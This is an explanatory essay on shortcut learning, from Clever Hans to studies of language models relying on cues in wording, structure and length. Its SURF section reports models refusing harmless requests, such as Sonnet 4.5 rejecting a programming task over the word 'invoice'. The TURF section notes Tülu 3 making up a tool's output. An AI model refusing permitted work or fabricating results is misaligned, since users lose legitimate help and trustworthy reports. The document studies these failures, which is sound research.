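# Shortcut Learning: How to Tell Whether a Model Has Learned a Skill or Responds to Cues

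## What a shortcut is and what it means to have a skill

Shortcut learning occurs when a trained system reaches right answers by a rule its designers didn't intend. An image classifier may recognise cows by the grass they stand on, and a language model may pick whichever answer the user seems to favour. Both can score as well as a system that has learned the task, until the grass or the user's opinion no longer goes with the right answer. A *cue* is a feature that accompanies the right answer in some data but doesn't make it right. The *core feature* is the property that makes it right. Psychologists found the same problem in animals long before machine learning, most famously in a horse in Berlin.

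### Clever Hans

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher who had given the horse something like a school education. Hans answered questions by tapping with a forefoot, and seemed able to add, divide, read, spell, work out the weekday of a date and recognise musical tones. Many people suspected fraud. In September 1904 a group of thirteen, including a circus manager and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, watched the performances and found no tricks. Hans had also answered strangers correctly when von Osten was away, which made a secret code between them unlikely. Much of the public took the group's report to mean that Hans could think, although the group had only looked for deliberate help and familiar kinds of signals.

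The experiments that followed, described in Oskar Pfungst's *Clever Hans* (1911), first varied whether the questioner knew the answer. When Hans was shown numerals that nobody else present could see, 8% of his 49 answers were right. When the questioner knew the numeral, 98% of 42 were right. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 problems right, compared with 29 of 31 when the two men repeated them knowing the total. A horse that could read or add would have done equally well in both conditions, so Hans's right answers had to come from the people in the courtyard rather than from reading or arithmetic. Even a bystander may have been enough. In a calendar test, Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, and his keeper, who was present, knew those 4.

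It was still unclear how the horse got the answer from the people. Von Osten believed that Hans could hear unspoken thoughts, and he had evidence for it. Hans got 19 of 20 answers wrong when his ears were covered or the sound was otherwise blocked, compared with none of the 28 he gave when sound could reach him. Pfungst repeated both kinds of trial and got right answers with the sound blocked. He attributed the original pattern to von Osten's expectations.

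Pfungst then varied whether the horse could see the questioner. With large blinders on, Hans was right in 2 of the 35 trials in which he could not see the questioner and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both cases, so discomfort could not explain the failures. Earlier trials with smaller blinders had been much less clear. In 39 of those 108 trials, nobody could be sure what Hans had seen, and he answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which made it look as though the horse needed no visual signs.

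The signs were tiny movements that the questioners did not know they were making. After asking a question, they leaned forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans started tapping. When the count reached the number they expected, their heads jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When a questioner asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent forward until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14, and 26 trials of this sort came out the same way. These trials are the most telling part of the investigation because Hans followed the cue even when it led to a wrong answer, whereas in the earlier tests Pfungst had taken the cue away.

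Hans also stopped when someone raised an elbow or a placard. Raised eyebrows seemed to work too, though Pfungst could not rule out a slight head movement along with them. Sideways movements had no effect. The zoologist Schillings, a well-known supporter of the horse, had tried to distract Hans by moving about and failed. He wrongly concluded that visual signs played no part, because he had not tried the movements Hans responded to.

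In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 conference lecture, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell presents Pfungst's work as an example to follow when testing AI. Researchers who study infants and animals routinely design control experiments to check for other strategies that could produce the same behaviour. Mitchell complains that people who evaluate AI models mostly report only accuracy on a benchmark.

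### The definition of a shortcut

A machine-learning model learns its rule from examples. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the right answers in the training data. Developers usually train language models in stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In *fine-tuning*, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples or rewards chosen to shape its behavior.

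To check the result, developers keep some examples out of training and test the model on them. Testing on this *held-out data* can reveal one failure, overfitting, in which a model answers correctly on its training examples but incorrectly on new examples of the same kind. But developers normally split the data at random, so any cues that run through the training data also run through the held-out data. Statisticians call two such samples independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.

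The standard definition of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on the training data and on i.i.d. test data but fails on data that differ from them systematically. A systematic difference between the training data and the data a model is now given is called a *distribution shift*. Only some of all possible rules fit the training data, and only some of those also do well on an i.i.d. test. Shortcuts are the rules that do both but fail under a shift in which the intended rule still works. An ordinary test cannot expose a shortcut because the shortcut relies on a real regularity that the training and test data share.

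Geirhos and colleagues illustrate shortcut learning with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons, which were smaller, were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules work on these pictures and on new ones made the same way: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels, or by position. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the shapes elsewhere. Randomising the sizes would have exposed a network that relied on pixel count.

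Nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the rule that people wanted. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is in the eye of the beholder, so the definition can't identify a shortcut on its own. One must first say what the task is and which cases the answer should hold for. This is often easy. Nobody who wanted a diagnosis, for example, would accept the method one classifier used to find pneumonia in X-ray scans. It worked on scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The classifier had learned to recognise the hospital system, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and combined this with how common pneumonia was there.

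### Three models with the same score

Let Y be the label (the right answer), C the core feature, and Z1, ..., Zk the cues. In the star-and-moon task, Y is "star" or "moon", C is shape, Z1 could be position, and Z2 could be size. For a task with two possible answers, we can record each feature as the answer it points to. Then C always equals Y, because the core feature determines the right answer. How often a cue equals Y depends on the data. The distribution shifts that matter here change the relation between the cues and Y but not the relation between C and Y.

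Now suppose that in the training data, and in the held-out data that go with them, every cue agrees with Y on every example. Three quite different models could come out of the training:

- A **single-cue model** answers with Z1 and ignores everything else.
- A **many-cue model** combines Z1 to Zk, for instance by taking a majority vote.
- A **core-feature model** answers with C.

All three models score 100% on the held-out data. If a shift then makes each cue point to either answer at random, the single-cue and many-cue models fall to 50%, the accuracy of guessing, while the core-feature model stays at 100%. Real models can mix these rules, using C on some inputs and cues on others, or combining C and the cues on the same input.

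Cues in real data are seldom perfect, but a model that combines several of them can still score almost as high as the core-feature model. Take five cues that each agree with the label 95% of the time and whose errors are independent. The single-cue model scores 95%. A majority vote over all five is right about 99.9% of the time, although it uses C no more than the single-cue model does. A very high score may therefore reflect the presence of many cues. The many-cue model is also harder to expose than Hans was, because an experimenter who scrambles only Z1 leaves the other four cues in place.

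### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists have long distinguished *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what a subject does on a given occasion. The three models perform alike on ordinary test data but differ in competence. A subject can also have an ability and still perform badly. A child may fail a test of whether she understands other people's beliefs because she did not follow the wording of the question, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). A language model can likewise fail because it cannot produce the required format, even when it gives the right answer the highest probability. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that we can infer a missing ability from a failure only if nothing else explains the failure equally well.

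Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, measured the gap between performance and competence in both directions with one set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a transformation, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked the models for the rule in words as well as the finished grid, and compared the rules with the ones the puzzle designers intended. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 instead proposed finding the values that occur least often, sorting them and returning the second smallest, which fits all the examples and happens to give the right grid.

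When the puzzles came as text, with each colour coded as a number, OpenAI's o3 got about 76% of the 480 grids right, and people working from images got 73%. But o3 gave an unintended or wrong rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. When o3 worked from images, its accuracy fell to 29%, yet it stated the intended rule on 40% of the puzzles. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the rules when it worked from text and understated it when it worked from images.

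A model's stated rule is part of its output and may not describe how the model works. Beger and colleagues checked whether the grids followed from the stated rules, and they did in over 90% of the cases examined. The comparison with people is less precise because about 19% of the human rules for right answers were too unclear to classify, and the people never saw the number codes. The models also date from 2025. These limits don't change the main finding that a model could score near or above the human level and still often follow unintended rules.

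When it is unclear whether a model has learned a skill or a shortcut, Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting it with a high-level ability if shortcut learning explains the result well enough. They borrow this maxim from the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, who warned in 1903 against explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process when a lower one would do. Van Duijn and colleagues point to the opposite mistake, dismissing an ability because the model did not reach it in a recognisably human way. The maxim is a reasonable basis for expecting whoever claims the ability to test it further, but it doesn't predict the result.

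### A working criterion for skill

The three models differ in what they would do if the input changed, which suggests a criterion for skill. A model has a *skill* to the extent that, across the cases the task covers, its answer would stay right if the cues changed while C stayed the same, and would change to the new right answer if C changed while the cues stayed the same. Hans failed both tests. His answer to the same sum changed when the questioner's head moved differently, and his answer stayed the same when the sum changed but the head movement did not.

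A model has a skill when it is right across changes in its surroundings, and robustness to cues follows from that. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, calls behaviour robust when small changes in the surroundings would not alter it, including changes that never actually occur. But Yetman also notes that a system can fail robustly, like someone who navigates with the map turned the wrong way round. A model that always answers "star", even when that is wrong, is perfectly robust to changes of position.

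Changing only the presentation is the easier half to test. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asked whether one person stood in front of another. They then repeated the test with some statements reworded but the facts unchanged ("Bob is behind Amy"). With 1,024 people in the line, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original versions, but on both versions in only 56.8% of the pairs. GPT-5-mini's average hardly moved, from 70.0% before the rewording to 72.0% after, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled out. On about a third of the pairs, it got exactly one version right. More reasoning before the answer helped a great deal. At high reasoning effort, the newer GPT-5.4 was almost perfect up to 1,024 people, but in a separate set with 2,048 it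 scored 94% on the original wording and 65% on the reworded version.

Jiang and Zhai treat answering every version correctly as a necessary condition for having the skill. A finite test can show that a model fails this condition but cannot prove that it meets it. In their own puzzles, for example, the questions always concerned the two people at the ends of the line, so a single statement that puts Amy in front of anybody is enough to show that she is at the front. A model could use this cue to answer every rewording correctly without linking the statements into an order.

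The criterion therefore needs a stated range, and it allows for degrees of skill, since a model can have a skill for short lines but not for long ones. Using a cue does not count against a model that would still be right without the cue. The criterion also does not specify a mechanism, so it leaves open whether a large enough set of rules of thumb amounts to a skill.

Since no one can try every change of cue, researchers also look inside the model. Each layer of a network produces a set of numbers, its *activations*, as the network processes an input. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on those activations to test whether a property, such as C, can be read from them. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer off the model, and that a property a probe can decode may play no part in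 what the model does. Finding C inside a network with a probe therefore doesn't show whether the network uses C or Z1 to answer.

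## How training leads models to rely on cues

The usual training procedure does not distinguish a cue from a core feature. It measures the *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the right answers a low probability, then computes the *gradient*, which describes how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. *Gradient descent* repeatedly shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), each step uses a random batch of examples instead of the whole training set. The model therefore tends to learn whichever feature lowers the loss soonest, which is often a cue if the cue is simple and nearly always right.

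Once the model has learned the cue, training does less to teach it anything else. For tasks with two possible answers, developers often use the logistic loss, which depends on each example's *margin*. The margin is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. An example with margin m influences the next step in proportion to 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 when the model is undecided (m = 0) and about 0.05 when m = 3. This holds however the model reached its answer, so an example that the model gets confidently right by using a cue contributes very little to learning the core feature.

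### A cue in the XOR task

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses this process mathematically in a small network. Each input is a list of d numbers, all either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called "exclusive or" (XOR). This rule is the core feature, and it is hard to learn because each of the two numbers alone matches the label only half the time. The third number is a cue. It equals the label except on a share λ of the examples, so a smaller λ means a stronger cue. The remaining numbers are random noise.

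With λ = 10%, a network that always answers with the third number scores 90%. It gets every example right in the majority group, where this cue agrees with the label, and every example wrong in the minority group, where the cue and label disagree. Its *worst-group accuracy*, meaning its accuracy on the combination of cue and label where it does worst, is therefore zero.

The network has one layer of neurons between input and output. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by an output weight. The network averages these results and outputs the sign of the average. The weights start small and random, and every training step uses fresh examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked each neuron's weight on the third number (the cue weight) and the size of its weights in the direction that detects XOR (the core weight).

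In the first phase, the cue weights grow much larger than the core weights. Some neurons start with a cue weight whose sign conflicts with that of their output weight, so they push the network away from the cue's answer. Training corrects these signs almost immediately. After that, the cue weight u grows on each step by an amount proportional to η(u + θ), where η is the learning rate (which sets the step size) and θ is the scale of the starting weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the core weight v grows by at most an amount proportional to η(v + θ/√d), where d is the number of values in each input. Both weights compound, but the constant term is √d times smaller for the core weight, which is 100 times smaller when each input has 10,000 values.

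The gap arises because the core feature, unlike the cue, is useful only when the network combines the first two numbers. More weight on the third number lowers the loss immediately. More weight on the first number helps only if the neuron already has a suitable weight on the second, and small random starting weights barely provide one. At this stage, the network has learned much less of the core feature than of the cue, although nothing is suppressing the core feature. By the end of the phase, the network's answer follows the third number on almost every input.

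The second phase takes up most of the training, and in it the cue suppresses the core feature. The network has a margin of about +γ on the majority group and −γ on the minority group, where γ grows with the square of the cue weights. As the majority examples lose influence, the cue weight grows more slowly. Its growth is proportional to ηu(1 − λ − ψ(γ)), where ψ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ). The core weight's growth slows even more, because its upper limit shrinks roughly in proportion to e^−γ.

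When the cue is close to perfect, the core feature stays suppressed for about as long as the same kind of network would need to learn XOR without the cue. By then, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group as d increases. This result is the main theorem, which requires λ to shrink faster than 1/log d as the inputs get longer. The theorem covers a training run of a particular length, so it does not rule out the network learning XOR later.

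If λ stays fixed, each minority example eventually has a strong influence on training because the network misclassifies it with high confidence. The two groups push the cue weight in opposite directions, and it stops growing when their effects cancel, at γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ). But both groups push the core weight upward, so it can continue to grow.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified version with a single neuron, the examples' combined influence on the core weight falls from 1/2 at the start to 2λ(1 − λ) when the cue weight stops growing. That is 0.18 for λ = 10% and about 0.02 for λ = 1%. The core feature still overtakes the cue eventually, but by their formula, cutting λ from 10% to 1% multiplies the time this takes by between four and five, and cutting it again to 0.1% multiplies that time by nearly seven.

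No such proof exists for the full network, but simulations with inputs of 100 numbers support the idea. For large enough λ, the cue weights rose and then fell, and around step 500 several neurons began to learn XOR. The neurons split into groups, some responding mainly to the cue and others to the core feature. At the larger values of λ, the network eventually classified both the majority and the minority correctly, and it still had its cue neurons after learning the core feature.

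Some methods for correcting shortcuts depend on this order of events. One, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly and then gives extra weight to the examples it got wrong, on the assumption that the cue is misleading in those examples. The XOR analysis supports this assumption if the brief training lasts through the first phase. If training stops earlier, the model's mistakes may have little to do with the cue.

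How a model is trained can also affect how much it relies on a cue. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) used handwritten digits coloured red or green, where colour was the cue and the core feature was whether the digit was below five. The network learned colour quickly and relied mainly on the digit only later. Adding random noise to the images made the network rely more on colour, while using smaller batches reduced that reliance. In their theory, gradient descent on the whole training set favours the shortcut, while stochastic gradient descent on small batches favours the core feature.

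This result and the XOR result are both about SGD, but they rest on different assumptions, which may explain why they seem to conflict. LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR proof requires batches large enough to average out most of the randomness that Li and colleagues consider helpful. Li and colleagues also assume that the network already contains separate parts for the cue and the core feature, whereas the XOR analysis starts before any such parts exist.

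### Which shortcuts question-answering models learned first

Real training data often contain several cues at once. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, compared how readily two language models of the time, BERT and RoBERTa, learned different ones. In one task, the model had to find the answer to a question in a passage. The researchers selected training questions on which three shortcuts all worked:

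- looking in the first sentence
- looking in the sentence that shared the longest run of words with the question
- picking the only name of the right type, such as the only person when the question began with "who"

They then tested the models on questions where only one of the shortcuts worked. The models did best when the answer was in the first sentence, and their scores on those questions rose steeply in the first several hundred training steps. They also did better when only one of the other two shortcuts worked than when none did. The models had therefore learned a mixture of shortcuts, like the many-cue model in the previous section. Theoretical work on margins also suggests that networks will combine cues.

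In multiple-choice tests, the cues included a word that often appeared in correct options, such as "and" in the exam dataset RACE, and the number of words an option shared with the passage and question. The models relied more on shared words early in training and more on the word common in correct options by the end. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the design of such models may make shared words easy to spot, while learning which word signals a correct option in a particular dataset takes hundreds of training steps. How easy a cue is to learn therefore depends partly on what the model can already do.

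The researchers also estimated how much information a model needs to learn the answers when only one shortcut is available. For BERT on the NaturalQuestions dataset, the estimate was about 6 kilobits for the first-sentence shortcut and about 12 for each of the others. Models usually relied on the shortcut that required less information, but not always. On the SQuAD dataset, RoBERTa needed less information for word matching than for position but still relied more on position.

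When a shortcut was easy to learn, the models needed a smaller share of counterexamples in the training data to do equally well on questions where it worked and questions where it failed. For shortcuts that were harder to learn, changing that share was not enough. The order in which a model learns its cues is therefore a poor predictor of which will be hardest to remove.

### Cues from separately built training sets

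For language models, many cues come from how developers assemble the training data. Developers typically combine many datasets for *post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Each dataset is meant to teach something different, such as writing code, refusing harmful requests or correcting false claims, but each also has its own patterns of wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn to use these patterns to select which behaviour to produce. A pattern of wording then becomes a *trigger*, a cue that sets off a particular behaviour.

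When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model did the same with most small sums, although it was less likely to when the two numbers were equal or one was twice the other.

Murray and colleagues asked Haiku whether 2+5=7 in about 60 ways, 20 times each. It wrongly said no every time to "Does 2+5=7?" and "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never to "Can 2+5=7?" or "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Putting brackets around 2+5 also removed the error. They found no clear rule behind these results. Someone who tested only one wording could have concluded that the model couldn't check simple sums, or that it had no trouble with them.

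#### Searching for misplaced behaviour with SURF

To find such failures systematically, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. It needs only a model's answers, so it works on commercial models whose internals are secret. The user first describes the failure to look for, such as contradicting a user who is right. SURF then looks for prompts that produce it, using a large list of prompt attributes such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "mentions a programming concept". One round works as follows:

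1. SURF picks up to five attributes at random and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. It typically does this 360 times.
2. The model under test answers each prompt.
3. Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails in the specified way. Scores above 70 stand for unmistakable failures.
4. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts from this round and earlier ones. Each attribute's new weight is the sum of the scores of the kept prompts that contain it.

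In the next round, SURF picks attributes in proportion to these weights. Suppose the kept prompts have scores of 90, 80 and 40. An attribute found only in the first two gets a weight of 170, and one found only in the third gets 40, so SURF picks the first attribute about four times as often as the second. The search usually settles within 5 to 15 rounds. The researchers ran around 15 searches in parallel because each tended to reach a different result.

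They looked for five behaviours in situations where the behaviour was inappropriate: writing code, analysing a problem while ignoring the user's distress, using mathematics, contradicting the user, and refusing a harmless request. For each model and behaviour, the table gives the percentage of the 75 final search results that were real failures.

| Behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
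|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 28 | 15 | 32 | 0 | 12 | 4 | 47 |
| Analysis | 12 | 91 | 39 | 63 | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Mathematics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 13 |
| Contradiction | 52 | 39 | 9 | 23 | 12 | 13 | 85 |
| Refusal | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

SURF searches for failures, so its scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use. A score of 100 means that it found many harmless prompts that the model refused. The attributes came from the training prompts of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), which may have made Tülu 3's failures easier to find. Still, every model had some failures. For example, Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request and cited the request's financial vocabulary, such as "invoice" and "voucher".

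When the researchers reworded the prompts that were best at causing failures and sampled many answers to each, the models usually still failed tens of percent of the time. But the tests mostly used single prompts with no other context. Adding the long instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its own apps greatly reduced the failures, though some remained.

#### Tracing failures to the training data with TURF

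The companies behind most of these models keep their training data secret, so Murray and colleagues used Tülu 3, whose data are public, to investigate where triggers come from. Their second tool, TURF, takes a failed answer and searches for training examples that could have caused it.

First, a language model writes ten short descriptions of every training prompt and ten of every training answer. TURF groups the prompt descriptions by meaning into 25,000 clusters. Given a failed answer, it identifies the features most responsible for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers. It then counts how many of the prompts for those answers fall in each cluster. The suspected trigger is the feature of the failed prompt that belongs to the cluster with the highest count.

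Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unwanted code when a prompt used elaborate language. TURF linked this to formal vocabulary, which appeared in 831 of the 1,000 matches. In the training data, 85% of the roughly 2,000 uses of "elucidate" come from a single coding dataset. Small datasets can have an effect too. Only 220 of the roughly 940,000 training examples teach Tülu 3 that Ai2 made it, but the model sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

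Some of the triggers made Tülu 3 worse at tasks it could otherwise do. One of its mathematics datasets contains many questions with LaTeX, a code for typesetting formulas, and many answers that call a Python tool for algebra. Tülu 3 has no access to this tool and sometimes makes up the tool's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to other mathematics questions without changing the problems, the model tried to use the tool 50% more often and its accuracy fell.

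Another test used 1,500 logic questions written in the style of a Tülu 3 dataset that asks for very short answers. Tülu 3 wrote 70% less on average, often giving a single word with no working, and its accuracy fell by 14%. The accuracy of Qwen2-7B, a model from another developer, barely changed. A benchmark that happened to use this style would therefore understate what Tülu 3 can do.

#### Testing causes by changing the data

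A high count in TURF shows that a prompt feature and a behaviour occur together in the training data. To test whether the data cause the behaviour, Murray and colleagues changed the data and trained new models. They started with a dataset of about 11,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3 to challenge users' false assumptions. About 250 of the prompts are questions about when someone invented something they didn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 had learned to reject true claims in the same form, including that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

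The researchers varied the number of these false-premise questions in the training data, and the number of similar questions with a true premise and a straightforward answer. Removing false-premise questions or adding true-premise ones made the models reject fewer true claims, and every version still rejected more than 90% of the false claims. The added true-premise questions made the wording of a question less informative, so the models had to take more account of whether the claim was true.

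Leaving out the rest of the 11,000 prompts also lowered the general tendency to contradict users, which suggests that different parts of the data can reinforce the same trigger. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a related difficulty in an attempt to stop a model from writing questionable fan fiction by filtering matching examples out of its preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers. Training on the remaining pairs still tended to strengthen the habit. The data from an earlier stage of fine-tuning contained a larger group of similar examples, and the paper suggests that related examples may have been enough to amplify what the model had already learned.

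Murray and colleagues ran a simpler experiment on the phrase "I hope it is correct", which Tülu 3 often adds to its answers to two-part mathematics problems. In the training data, 93% of the answers to such problems contain it. Models trained on the same problems with the phrase deleted never used it, so it did not come from pretraining. Training on a mix of answers with and without the phrase changed how often the models produced it.

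Cues of this kind generally persisted after Tülu 3's later preference training and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, though some grew stronger and others weaker. They were also present in versions of the model with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the smallest followed them most consistently. Murray and colleagues could not predict which cues would grow stronger. Their data experiments covered only the earlier fine-tuning, so they don't show how changing the data would affect a model after the full training process.

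### Sentence structure as a cue

A cue can also be more abstract than a particular word or layout. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies *syntactic templates*, which are recurring sequences of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If questions about geography usually have one structure and questions about food another, a model might use the structure to work out what kind of answer to give. In the paper's example, a model answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to the nonsensical "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same structure.

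To test this, they fine-tuned three sizes of Ai2's OLMo 2 model on 21,606 examples built from facts in Wikipedia. Each kind of fact, such as the country a place is in or the genre of a work, had its own sentence structure. The sentences were deliberately vague, saying something like "one thing has an association with another", so that the words would not reveal the topic.

They then changed the wording in several ways and tested each version with the original structure for that kind of fact ("matching") and with a structure from another kind ("swapped"). These are the accuracies of the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters:

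| Wording | Matching structure | Swapped structure |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | 93% | 56% |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase with a new structure | 84% | 50% |

Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the structure matched, but with the original wording, changing the structure cut accuracy by more than half. If the model had only memorised that Paris goes with France, changing the structure should have made little difference. A matching structure was not enough on its own, since accuracy was only 13% with random words. The "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example is therefore more extreme than the typical result.

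The vague wording also limits what this experiment can show, because it left structure as the main clue to which kind of fact was wanted. Using that clue was reasonable. The results show that models can learn to link structure with subject and will then apply that link to new prompts, but not that they rely on structure over wording when the wording makes the question clear.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models they had not trained, using FlanV2, an existing collection of instructions. For each item, they separated the templates on which the model had answered correctly from the rest, then replaced words with synonyms. When judging whether tweets were positive or negative, OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 85% with the templates on which it had answered correctly and 48% with the rest. GPT-4o scored 69% and 36%, while Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% in both cases. Borrowed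 templates could also change whether a model refused a request.

This second test gives weaker evidence than the controlled experiment that sentence structure can act as a cue. The researchers sorted the templates by the model's own success, so a model that was sensitive to wording for any reason would tend to do better on the first group. OLMo 2 is also the only model they know was trained on these data, and they call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative. The controlled experiment, however, doesn't show how much ordinary models depend on sentence structure.

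### Length and formatting in reward models

The scores that developers use to train a model can also lead it to rely on cues. Developers often guide a language model's reinforcement learning with a *reward model*, which scores answers. They train the reward model on pairs of answers in which people, or sometimes other models, have chosen the better one. The usual loss is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)), where R is the score and σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. The reward model can lower this loss by giving higher scores to answers with any feature that is more common among the chosen answers, whether or not that feature makes an answer better.

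Length is the standard example of such a cue. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that longer answers are over-represented among those chosen in preference data. Reward models can also favour features such as exclamation marks, according to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026). In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model with the usual loss. It picked the better answer 91% of the time on the easy part of a benchmark but only 41% on the hard part, where surface features are a less reliable guide. When they gave less weight to training pairs on which surface edits changed the model's scores most, accuracy on the hard part rose to 50%.

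Correcting a reward model's preference for long answers can make it favor short ones. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models choose between correct and incorrect answers to school mathematics problems, and varied the length of the correct answers. An older model was much more likely to choose the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length, were less likely to choose the correct answer when it was long, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long right one.

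## Testing for one suspected cue

An experimenter who suspects a particular cue can test for it in three ways, each giving stronger evidence than the one before. The first is to hide the core feature and see whether the model still finds the answer. The second is to hide the cue and see whether the model fails. The third is to make the cue and the core feature indicate different answers and see which one the model follows. Pfungst used the third when he made Hans tap past the right number.

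### Hiding the core feature

In a partial-input test, the experimenter removes the part of each question that the correct answer depends on. A model that still scores well above chance must be using something in the rest. A well-known early use was in natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false or does neither. The hypothesis alone doesn't determine the answer, but in 2018 several research groups trained classifiers on only the hypotheses and they did much better than chance. This was possible because the people who wrote the hypotheses had habits, such as using words like "nobody" when they needed a false statement. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) cites these results as evidence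 that models can do well on language inference for the wrong reasons.

A hypothesis-only classifier can show that a dataset contains usable cues, but not whether a different model trained on the full questions has learned them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer example of this difference. It examines CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect along with the answers. Because CLadder can always produce new questions, researchers had hoped that models could not pass by memorising old ones.

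Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple classifier that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. These features included each question's length, the first two probabilities in it and whether it contained words such as "increase". The random forest scored 87% on average. GPT-5.2 scored 76% when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first.

The random forest did well because CLadder builds its questions from templates. Many questions give the probability of an outcome with and without a treatment, then ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. The answer nearly always depends on which number is larger. Comparing the numbers is correct when nothing else influences both the treatment and the outcome, so it is a shortcut only because the questions are meant to cover harder cases too. In another type of question, the wording alone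 determines the answer, which is always "no" when the question asks whether one thing affects another and "yes" when it asks whether one thing does *not* affect another.

Language models may not use these cues. Clarke and colleagues also tested CounterBench, a separately built benchmark with similar questions. The random forest scored 79%, while every commercial model they tried scored between 48% and 53%. If the language models had learned the same rules as the random forest, they should have done better. Scores so close to chance, even from models that reasoned before answering, might also mean that something is odd about the questions or their answer key.

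Partial input can also test a particular model directly. Clarke and colleagues removed the background conditions from the CLadder questions, then the description of what causes what, then both. Without this information, the questions have no unique answer in the formal theory of causation. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers removed some or all of the probabilities needed for the calculation, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above the 50% they expected from guessing.

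The second result is stronger evidence against reasoning than the first. A reader who isn't told what causes what may assume the simplest arrangement, which often gives the right answer, so the small drop after removing the causal information is weak evidence. Without the probabilities, the models had nothing to calculate with, so they must have used the wording or subject of the question. In much of CLadder, knowing which story a question uses is often enough to predict the answer.

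#### Multiple-choice tests without the question

With multiple-choice benchmarks, experimenters usually hide the question and show only the answer options. A model that guesses among four options would score 25%. If the model being tested scores 40%, the simplest explanation is that it could find the answer to 20% of the questions from the options and guessed on the other 80%, getting a quarter of those right, which adds another 20%.

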